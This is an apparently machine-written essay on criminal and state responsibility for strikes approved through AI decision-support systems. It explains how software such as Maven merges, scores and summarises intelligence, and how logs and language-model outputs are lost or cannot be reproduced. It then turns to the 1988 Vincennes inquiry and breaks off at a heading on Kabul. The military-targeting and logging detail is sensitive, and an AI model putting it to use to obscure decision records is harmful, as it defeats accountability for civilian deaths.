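# Command responsibility when software assembles the intelligence picture and the picture cannot be reconstructed

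## Who answers for a strike: the law and the terms

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is the criminal liability of a superior who fails to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Its outlines come from the trials that followed the Second World War. A person who gives a criminal order is liable on a separate, simpler ground. Both forms of liability depend on what the commander knew. Much of that knowledge now comes from decision-support systems, which are software that gathers, combines, ranks or summarises information for a human who makes the decision.

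Suppose a commander in an operations centre approves an air strike on a building that the screen labels a headquarters, with no civilians shown nearby. The bomb kills eleven people, all civilians who lived there. Two months later an investigator asks to see what the commander saw. By then new data have overwritten the old, the contractor has updated the software twice, and nobody can reconstruct what the screen showed. The commander remembers an unambiguous label, but an analyst remembers attaching a warning that the address was out of date. Whether anyone committed a crime may depend on which of them is right. The operating picture, meaning the facts, inferences and assessments in front of the commander at the time of the decision, would have settled the question.

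### The steps of targeting

Armed forces divide targeting into steps, but the number of steps varies by doctrine. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Assigning responsibility requires a finer division, because different people act at different points.

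Once a commander has set the objectives, intelligence analysts find possible targets in imagery, intercepted communications and reports from the ground. Targeting staff nominate some of these for attack and usually rank them. Analysts then confirm what each nominated target is and who uses it, weapons specialists match a munition to it and estimate the harm to civilians, and a legal adviser may review the file. A commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, an aircrew or artillery unit carries it out, and analysts assess the damage. In practice, staff repeat steps, reverse their order or do several at once, and a target that appears suddenly may go through all of them in minutes.

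Software can be used at any of these points. Blanchard and Bruun describe reported systems that nominate people as targets because their movements resemble those of other suspects, others that follow a chosen target's location by mobile phone, and tools for assessing damage after an attack. The commander's approval is the formal decision, but the earlier steps have already determined much of what is being approved, and the commander cannot weigh a doubt that was lost during nomination.

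### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The legal debate about machines in targeting began with autonomous weapon systems, which, once someone activates them, identify and select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. A decision-support system describes, predicts or recommends. It may flag a vehicle in an image, forecast where a unit will move, or propose a target and a weapon. A person then interprets the output and decides whether to act on it. Unlike a false identification by an autonomous weapon, one by a decision-support system can kill only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so that person's belief is a central fact in any later case.

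How a force sets up a system matters more here than what the system is. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode the operator decides to engage, while in automatic mode the system engages by itself. Decision support can drift towards automatic operation without anyone changing a setting, if recommendations arrive so fast that the human merely passes them on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, contributes to the same drift. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many instances it appears to weaken it.

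Legal responsibility remains with people and states, not the software, a principle that governments have repeated in United Nations documents on military AI. The difficulty is proving who was responsible. Blanchard and Bruun point out that designers, developers and users shape a system's output at several stages, and that its internal workings may be hard to explain afterwards. Both problems also arise with autonomous weapons, but with decision support they affect more of the targeting process, including stages long before anyone considers a particular strike.

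### The rules of attack

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, is the fullest treaty statement of the rules. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran had signed but not ratified it, and Israel had not signed. The core rules also bind these three states as customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and regard it as binding.

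Distinction means that an attacker must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may attack only combatants and military objects. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An old label is therefore weak evidence, because a warehouse that held rockets last year may hold grain today. The Protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that the enemy is not using a house, a school or a place of worship for military action.

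Even when the target is military, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker may expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this, and the commander has to weigh lives against military advantage without a common unit. Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach.

The duty to take precautions in attack requires doing everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians. Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty of verification on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it applies to targeting staff as well as the commander. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. Civilians must receive effective advance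 warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

"Feasible", "expected" and "anticipated" all refer to the time before the weapon lands. Lawyers therefore apply a reasonable commander standard, which judges a decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, rather than by hindsight or the casualty count.

*Duty of commanders*, an entry in an online guide to humanitarian law, stresses that a commander can violate the law of war without committing a war crime as the International Criminal Court defines it. The Protocol forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, while the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" harm. The Statute has no equivalent crime of disproportionate attack for civil wars, though it does punish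 intentional attacks on civilians. It also does not list failure to verify a target as a separate crime.

### Three routes to a commander's liability

A commander can be liable for ordering or committing a crime, for failing to prevent one, or for failing to punish one.

A person in authority who instructs others to do something that amounts to a crime is directly liable for ordering it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who orders a crime that is then committed or attempted. It also covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is not criminally responsible, so a pilot's innocence need not protect the commander who sent the aircraft. The customary counterpart to liability for ordering is Rule 152 in the study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International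 Humanitarian Law* (2026) restates the substance of the rule, that commanders are criminally responsible for war crimes committed on their orders.

The hard part of an ordering charge is the mental element, the intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence that an offence requires. Unless another provision sets a different test, article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. It defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it negates that mental element. A commander who honestly took a block of flats for a headquarters, because the screen showed it as one, did not mean to attack civilians. Read literally, article 32 can excuse even a careless mistake, though not every tribunal has excused such mistakes.

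A commander who ordered nothing can still be accused of failing to prevent a crime. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, article 86 of the Protocol and customary Rule 153 all impose liability on superiors who do too little about their subordinates' crimes. The superior must have had effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish those crimes, and must have failed to take the measures within their power. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* adds that this is not strict liability, because the superior's knowledge cannot be presumed and a prosecutor must establish it from the circumstances.

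The texts word the knowledge requirement differently. Under the Protocol, superiors must have known, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. Under Rule 153, it is enough that the superior "had reason to know". Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known", but a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. The ICRC regards the military versions as essentially the same standard of constructive knowledge, under which the law treats a superior as knowing what the available signs pointed to. Software makes that view somewhat harder to maintain. If a database linked to the commander's terminal held a report that never appeared on the display, it is unclear whether the commander "had" the information, but "should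 have known" can more easily cover a commander who never searched for it.

To hold a superior criminally liable under command responsibility, a court must also find that a subordinate committed a crime. Software is not a subordinate, and if everyone down to the pilot relied in good faith on the same false intelligence picture, there may have been no crime for the superior to prevent.

The duty to punish arises after the event. Article 87 of the Protocol obliges states to require commanders who learn of a breach by subordinates to start disciplinary or criminal action where appropriate. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a commander to repress the crimes or submit the matter to the authorities competent to investigate and prosecute, and Rule 153 explicitly refers to punishing those responsible. This duty is separate from the duty to prevent. In case law collected by the Case Matrix Network,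 judges held that a superior who knew a crime was coming and let it happen cannot make up for that by punishing the culprits later.

### Crime, discipline and the responsibility of the state

A criminal trial judges an individual and uses the highest standard of proof in common use. Before the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor must convince the judges beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused need not rebut anything. The prosecutor needs only a "reasonable basis" to seek to open an investigation. The Court takes a case only when the states with jurisdiction are unwilling or genuinely unable to handle it themselves. The ICRC notes that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces and that no time limit applies to prosecution, so the question of what a commander saw may come up decades after the strike.

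Military discipline also applies to individuals, but it punishes failures of duty within the service, with penalties such as a reprimand or loss of command. It can cover carelessness that falls short of a crime. Article 86 of the Protocol allows for either "penal or disciplinary responsibility" but leaves the standard of proof for discipline to each country's military law. Where that law requires less proof than a criminal court does, an officer may be removed from command even if the record contains too little evidence for a conviction.

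Under article 91 of the Protocol, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A claimant need not show which officer was at fault, although whether the attack was unlawful may still depend on what its planners could have known. Article 91 does not set a standard of proof either, so the court or commission that hears the claim must set one. The Protocol also provides for an International Fact-Finding Commission, which can inquire into serious violations where the states concerned have accepted its competence. If the Commission cannot obtain enough evidence for factual and impartial findings, it must explain why.

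### What has to be shown about the commander's knowledge

Which evidence matters depends on the accusation. The table uses the Rome Statute's wording for ordering a crime and the Protocol's wording for precautions.

| Accusation | Fact about knowledge | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering an attack on civilians | The commander meant to strike these people or this object and was aware that they were civilian | At approval, and until recall is impossible |
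| Ordering a disproportionate attack | The commander was aware that the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive to the advantage anticipated | At approval, and until recall is impossible |
| Failing to prevent a crime | The superior knew, or had information or reason to know, that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes | While the superior could still intervene |
| Failing to punish a crime | The superior knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates had committed crimes | After the strike, from the time the information arrives |
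| Failing to take precautions (discipline or state responsibility) | What information planners and commander had, and what further checks were feasible | From planning until impact |

In the case of the eleven dead, a warning that appeared on the commander's screen would be evidence of awareness, though the prosecutor would still have to show that the commander read it and understood that the people inside were civilians. A warning that stayed in a database would be weak evidence for a charge of ordering, but it could still support a finding that the staff had failed to verify the target or that the state had breached its duty of precaution. A general further up the chain might never have looked at that screen, and the case against the general would depend on records of earlier reports of crimes in the unit and of what the general did after the damage assessment came in.

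## How software assembles the picture, and where its record is lost

Before a label appears on a commander's screen, software takes in sensor data and database entries, detects objects, works out which records refer to the same place, combines and scores them, ranks the results and summarises them for display. These steps add information the commander needs, but they also discard details that an investigator may later want. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the American armed forces' main software platform for intelligence and targeting.

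### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Operators then experimented with the tool and began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, warn that a legal review of the original use may not cover the new one. Logs adequate for checking a video tool may also lack the information needed to explain a strike.

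Palantir, a data-analytics company, is the main contractor for Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform puts all its data on a single map. In public demonstrations, a user selects a target that software has detected, compares the weapons available to hit it, orders the strike and watches the result without changing systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. A smaller staff also leaves fewer people who can recall how a target was chosen.

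Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Maven had over 50,000 users, and Stanley called it a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the forward-deployed operator to the President. The statement does not mention keeping a record of what those users saw.

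The system has grown since. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that it had passed 100,000 users by September and that the 13,000 strikes took place over 38 days. That is about 340 a day. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect in October.

Palantir says its commercial platform powers Maven, and it publishes manuals for that platform. Maven's settings are classified, so the manuals show what the platform allows but not which features any headquarters has switched on.

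### Sensor data, database entries and machine detection

Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, many in incompatible formats. During intake, software converts the data to a common format and attaches a time and place to each item. This saves analysts a great deal of time. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, estimated that they used to spend 97% of their time just collecting data.

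Conversion drops any information that the common format has no field for. A remark such as "not visited since 2019" may survive only in a free-text note that no later step reads. Dates are especially easy to lose because a record can have separate dates for when someone last checked the building, when someone last edited the entry, and when the software imported it. If the display shows only the import date, a seven-year-old assessment looks current.

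The record of intake disappears mainly because updates overwrite it. A working database normally holds only the current value of each field. Palantir's *How user edits are applied* describes the indexed data that users query as "ephemeral", though the company keeps the source datasets permanently in a separate store. In the Palantir user forum thread *Question on Backups for Palantir Foundry Ontology Edits*, arac_codespace mentions a way to "time-travel" to earlier versions of a dataset. An overwritten row may therefore be recoverable if nobody has deleted the older versions and an investigator knows which dataset supplied it.

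Palantir's edit history is optional and misses the most common kind of change. According to the company's *Enable user edit history*, it covers edits that people make directly, but not updates that arrive automatically through a data pipeline, even when those updates change what users see. Palantir's *Edit History* calls it an immutable audit trail, and ordinary users cannot delete entries. But whoever configures the system can switch the feature off, which permanently deletes the existing history for that type of object.

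In machine detection, a computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video and labels it with a yellow box on the user's screen. Such models typically give each object a confidence score and report only those that score above a threshold. An ambulance that falls just below the threshold gets no box, and a busy analyst may never look at that part of the frame. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Because of this volume, nobody has seen most of the images or can recall what they showed.

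Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. But a log entry that an analyst clicked "confirm" does not record how long they looked or at which frames. If the force deletes the video after a fixed period and keeps only the box and its label, nobody can repeat the check. Running the detector again would require both the original video and the version of the model in use that day.

### Entity resolution, fusion and scoring

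The same building can appear in one database under a street address, in another as a set of coordinates, and in an intercepted call under a nickname. In a step called entity resolution, software compares names, locations, telephone numbers and other details, and merges records that match closely enough to be treated as the same person, place or object. The analyst then gets one page about the building instead of a dozen separate records.

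A wrong match is hard to notice because the merged page looks complete. Suppose two buildings stand 30 metres apart and an old report gives coordinates accurate only to 50 metres. Software may attach the report to either building, and the page will show the report without the margin of error that made the match doubtful. To check the match, an investigator needs the separate records, the match score and the rule that set the threshold. The software can also regroup the records when new data arrive, so the page an investigator opens may combine different records from those the commander relied on.

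Fusion combines the matched records into one description and resolves contradictions between them. Palantir's software offers two rules for conflicts between a user's edit and the source data. By default, the user's edit prevails even if the source data later changes. If an analyst marks a site as active and the source database changes it to inactive two years later, the software still shows it as active. Under the other rule, according to Palantir, the software compares the time of the edit with a timestamp in the source row and ignores the edit if the row is newer. An analyst's correction to a label can therefore disappear when the row gets a later timestamp, even if nobody has reconsidered the label.

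Neither rule is unreasonable, but the finished page might not show which one applied, or that there was a contradiction. A commander who reads "active" then cannot tell whether every source agreed or one person's old edit overrode a newer report.

Scoring then turns the combined evidence into a number, such as the probability that a building stores weapons. Staff can use this number to compare hundreds of sites, but it does not show how many separate observations lie behind it. Three entries that agree may reflect three people who each saw weapons, or one person whose report two others copied. If the scoring software treats every entry as independent, it counts the copied report three times.

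### Ranking

Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the forces available for a strike. In the demonstrations CSIS describes, it worked within limits on time to strike, distance and fuel. These limits affect whether a strike is practical, not whether the target has been correctly labelled. Other systems rank the targets themselves. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative example in which analysts receive a ranked target list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. When the target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate.

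A ranking orders options by priority and, in practice, removes those below the part of the list that people have time to read. An option ranked eleventh may never reach the commander, even if it poses less risk to civilians. To judge whether other options were feasible, an investigator would want the whole list, the weights that produced its order and any earlier versions. A live list doesn't keep these by itself, because it re-sorts whenever new data arrive, and a request for new options can replace the old ones on the screen.

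### The language-model summary

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). In Maven, such models power interactive assistants and tools for analysing documents that users upload, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. A former technical head of the programme said that the models can also find patterns in thousands of machine detections. A model's summary gives a commander a readable account of material that nobody could get through in the time available.

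A model's summary of an entry has to leave things out, and qualifications are easy to cut. "Listed as a weapons store; last verified in 2019; no recent imagery" becomes "weapons store". Every word of the shorter version comes from the entry, but the reader no longer sees the reasons to doubt it. The request also affects what the model leaves out, so an analyst who asks about a building's military significance will get a different summary from one who asks how reliable the evidence is.

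To explain an omission, an investigator needs the question, any standing instructions the software added to it, the documents it retrieved, the model version and the exact text of the answer. Without the question and the documents, the investigator cannot tell whether a missing date was absent from the documents or the model left it out. A document that a user uploaded for a single query may never have been in the main database.

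Palantir's commercial tools can capture much of this for a limited time. Palantir's *Observability* describes traces that show the inputs and outputs of operations, including calls to language models, and a viewer that covers seven days of execution history. The run history in Palantir's *AIP Logic metrics* covers the same period. An organisation can export its logs to keep them longer, but the company cautions that export may not be available to every customer, and under Palantir's *Configure logging [Beta]* only the organisation's administrators can set it up. If nobody set up export before the strike, an investigator who arrives a month later may find the query gone from the viewer and no other copy.

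Models also get replaced. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir says its software can work with different models, which makes such a change easier, but a summary from the first weeks of the Iran campaign would still have come from a model that the order required agencies to abandon.

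### Why a rerun can give a different answer

An investigator who has the question, the documents and the model can try to regenerate the summary by recomputation, which means running the same software on the same inputs to get the same output. This usually works with ordinary database software but often fails with a language model.

Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so the same input should produce the same text.

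In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a language model gives the same output each time it receives the same request at temperature zero. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the open model Qwen3-235B was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

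The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives zero, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds the numbers for each request. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, and the choice of token affects all the text the model generates after it.

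In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report one such reversal. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four small models in twelve configurations, varying the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size. On competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy varied across the configurations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers by about 9,000 tokens. Greater numerical precision removed nearly all the variation. These figures come from long chains of mathematical reasoning, so they do not predict how often a short intelligence summary would change, but the rounding works the same way.

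Researchers disagree about part of the cause. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel calculations finishing in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab says this plays no part in ordinary text generation, and that the main cause is the changing load on the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also treats the parallel-calculation explanation as incomplete, and adds that fixing the random seed, the number that makes a random draw repeatable, does not remove the effects of processing requests in batches. If load is the cause, an exact rerun on an ordinary server would require the same mix of requests as at the moment of the strike, which nobody is likely to have recorded.

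Some words in a summary are more likely than others to change when the software is rerun. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible effects where a token's probability was close to 0 or 1 and significant effects between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun would probably reproduce the name of a building, but it could much more easily add or drop the date someone last verified the entry, which may be the detail that matters in court.

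Engineers can remove the batch effect. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another widely used program that runs language models. In one test, the program produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, and only one in deterministic mode.

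Even then, the result holds only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists different processors, driver versions and library updates among the causes of changed results, and cites OpenAI's warning that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes a delivery system that upgrades hundreds of services without interrupting users. This helps security and lets people keep working, but the combination of software that produced a summary in March may no longer exist anywhere in April.

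A rerun can still suggest what the original summary contained. If 900 of 1,000 new summaries omit the date, the original probably omitted it too. But a rerun cannot establish what one commander read at a particular minute. For that, an investigator needs a replay, which shows exactly what was on the screen and requires a saved copy of the text rather than a working copy of the model.

### The display and the people who control its settings

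Palantir's documents describe a "live, synchronized view", a slightly different claim from Stanley's single pane of glass, which suggests that everyone looks at the same thing. Users share the underlying data, but software of this kind draws each screen when a user opens or refreshes it, using the data at that moment and the user's access rights, filters and map view. An analyst may have a warning open in a side panel while the commander, zoomed out, sees only a red marker. A minute later both screens have changed, and no copy of either remains unless the system saved what it drew.

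A commander's approval can refer to something other than what the commander read. When a user submits a form in Palantir's commercial software, the server reloads the relevant record, and Palantir does not guarantee that it will be the version on the user's screen. If someone has switched on the action log for that form, the log keeps the submitted values and the context at that time. The log would be good evidence of what the commander approved, but weaker evidence of what else the commander could see.

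In a 2025 dispute over a different system, the prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the missing record was a basic log of user activity. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, led the work, with Palantir as a partner. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes an internal Army memo: "we cannot see what users are doing". According to the memo, any authorised user could open all applications and data, and the system did not log their actions. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir replied that the review had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army has since resolved the faults, according to Collins (2025), but soldiers had the prototype before anyone could reconstruct which users had viewed which data.

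Contractors often control the settings that determine which records are kept. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer for NGC2, with Palantir's Foundry as a component (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, lists dependence on proprietary "black box" models and commercial clouds as a serious concern for transparency and data management. For several years, a government mapping agency produced Maven's computer-vision models, Palantir integrated the software and Anthropic supplied the language model. Someone investigating a strike from that period may have to ask all three for records, and none of them alone could explain the whole picture.

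### A constructed case: the clinic listed as a weapons store

The following case is hypothetical and does not describe any real strike, including the one on a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A targeting database lists a building as a weapons store, in an entry last verified in 2019. The building is now a clinic. A marker on a shared map and a sentence in an intelligence report also identify it as a weapons store. The software treats these three indicators as independent and calculates a 94% probability that the building is a military store. A language model then writes in a summary that three sources agree the building is a weapons store, but omits the 2019 verification date.

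| Time | Event | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 14:02 | The summary and the 94% figure appear on the commander's screen | The system saves no copy of the screen |
| Day 0, 14:06 | The commander approves the strike | A log keeps the commander's name and the time |
| Day 0, 14:31 | The weapon hits the clinic | The strike report repeats the label "weapons store" |
| Day 3 | An automatic update overwrites the database row | The old label and the 2019 date disappear from the database |
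| Day 11 | The contractor replaces the language model | Nobody can rerun the model that wrote the summary |
| Day 30 | An investigator arrives and asks what the commander saw | The log and the strike report remain, along with people's memories |

The commander had four minutes to read the summary before approving the strike, and another 25 minutes passed before impact.

The 94% comes from a standard calculation with odds. Suppose that, before considering any indicator, staff would expect one in five such buildings to be a military store. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that each indicator turns up four times as often at real stores as at other buildings, so that each one multiplies the odds by 4. If the three are independent, meaning that none of them came from another or from a shared source, the calculation is:

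0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or 94%.

Now suppose that whoever placed the map marker copied it from the database, and that the author of the intelligence report relied on the map. Once the database entry existed, the marker and the sentence would have followed whether or not the building held any weapons. They add no evidence, and only one multiplication is justified:

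0.25 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, so on the available evidence the building was as likely to be something else as a military store. The entry's date is missing. If the entry were old enough that it should multiply the odds by 2 instead of 4, the probability would fall to 33%.

The commander would have seen the same screen in either case, with three sources in agreement and a figure of 94%. Determining whether 94% or 50% was right requires provenance, the recorded chain from each item in the picture back to its sources and the steps that changed it. Even a perfect rerun of the scoring software would not show which was right, because it would calculate 94% from the same three entries every time.

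## Reconstructing what the commander saw

An investigator who arrives a month after a strike, as in the clinic case, has to rebuild the operating picture from whatever evidence survives. The order in which the investigator works matters, because some evidence is lost within days and witnesses may change their accounts once they learn what the data contain.

### The order of work

The investigator first sends a written preservation order to every organisation that may hold part of the record, including contractors. The order requires each to suspend automatic deletion, keep old software versions and export any log that is about to expire. Nobody can halt a live targeting database during a war, so technicians copy its current state and whatever earlier versions they can find. They calculate a hash for each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and list everyone who handles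 that copy.

The next task is to fix the time of decision, which is hard because systems and people use different clocks. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the official report on an airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down, puts the plane's take-off at 06:47 Greenwich time and 10:17 local time in Iran. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of the same event, gives 09:47. After converting all the times to one clock, the investigator looks for the minute when the target first came to the commander's attention, the minute of approval, and the last minute when someone could have called the weapon back. A click on "approve" may only confirm a decision the commander had already given aloud.

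The next step is to list who saw which screen. Login records help, and seating plans help when several people may have watched one wall display under a single account. The list should include each user's access rights, filters and map view.

To find out what the screen showed, the investigator first looks for a saved image or recording of it. Without one, technicians can try to rebuild the display from the data and settings in use at that minute, marking each element as recorded, rebuilt or inferred. The Vincennes investigators marked their timeline in a similar way, underlining every event that came from the ship's data tapes and warning that they had estimated some of the other times.

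Investigators then have to trace each item on the screen to its source. For a database entry, this means finding the original report and its date. A language-model summary requires more information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know the model version, its instructions and who approved them. In many organisations these details are scattered across development tools, configuration files and email threads. A military investigator can expect them to be similarly scattered, and also subject to security classification.

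The investigator also needs to know what other information the commander could have obtained from unopened panels, linked databases, analysts on a chat channel and aircraft that could have taken another look. For each source, the investigator needs to establish how long getting the information would have taken and whether the commander had that much time.

Investigators should take testimony early, although comparing it with the reconstruction is the last step. Witnesses should give their first accounts separately and before they see the reconstruction. In the Vincennes inquiry, preliminary interviews began on 6 July 1988, two days before the first results from the tapes arrived.

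### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. Seven minutes after take-off, Captain William Rogers fired two missiles, which killed about 290 people.

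The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its data on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, and a Navy laboratory in Virginia signed for them the next day and copied them. The copies were complete except for a tiny part of one non-critical tape. Analysts could use them to follow the airliner second by second, work out which buttons many of the operators had pressed, and recover the figures on their readouts. The recorded data differed sharply from what the crew had reported.

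| Question | The ship's report later that day | The tapes, at missile launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s | Only the civilian code that the airport had assigned |

The 7,800-foot reading was real, but it came from a different moment than the crew remembered. One operator remembered seeing it at a range of ten miles, before the missiles hit, and told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, traced the air control supervisor's memory of the same figure to 33 seconds after impact, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

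The tapes also provided a possible explanation for the F-14 label. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off and then left his equipment set to receive signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and the operator would have seen its code as Flight 655's. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, thought this plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source of the signal.

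Investigators could establish what the system held and what many operators had in front of them, but they could not extract the display data for Captain Rogers's position or those of two senior officers beside him. They therefore relied on inference and testimony for what Rogers saw. They knew from the system's design that the large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Rogers testified that he relied on what his officers told him. Crist accepted that Rogers had kept his display on the gunboats.

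The tape could still show what information was available near Rogers. The anti-air warfare officer told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, without checking his own readout, which would have shown a climb. Crist issued the officer a letter of censure for this. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, did not think the officer was culpable, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Crist thought the false report "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the issue either way. No tape could resolve their disagreement, which was about how much weight Rogers gave the report in under a minute.

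Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct, and judged that Rogers acted prudently on the information he used. But he also wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the system's data alone. Both findings depend on the tapes. Without them, the inquiry would have had only the crew's memories, which described an F-14 in a dive. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* shows that Defense Department officials were publicly describing the flight in similar terms before the tape findings came out.

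Why someone reported a descent is still uncertain. Fogarty suggested that an operator misread his display, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Cox instead points to the airliner's track number, which had changed from 4474 to 4131. The system had given the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got correctly described the jet. The 1988 timeline offers some support, since an operator did briefly select 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having shared the number 4131, but an officer could still have used an out-of-date number. The published timeline, parts of which the Pentagon redacted, does not contain Rogers's question, and it relies on what people recalled hearing for the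 altitude reports on the ship's internal circuits.

### Kabul, August 2021

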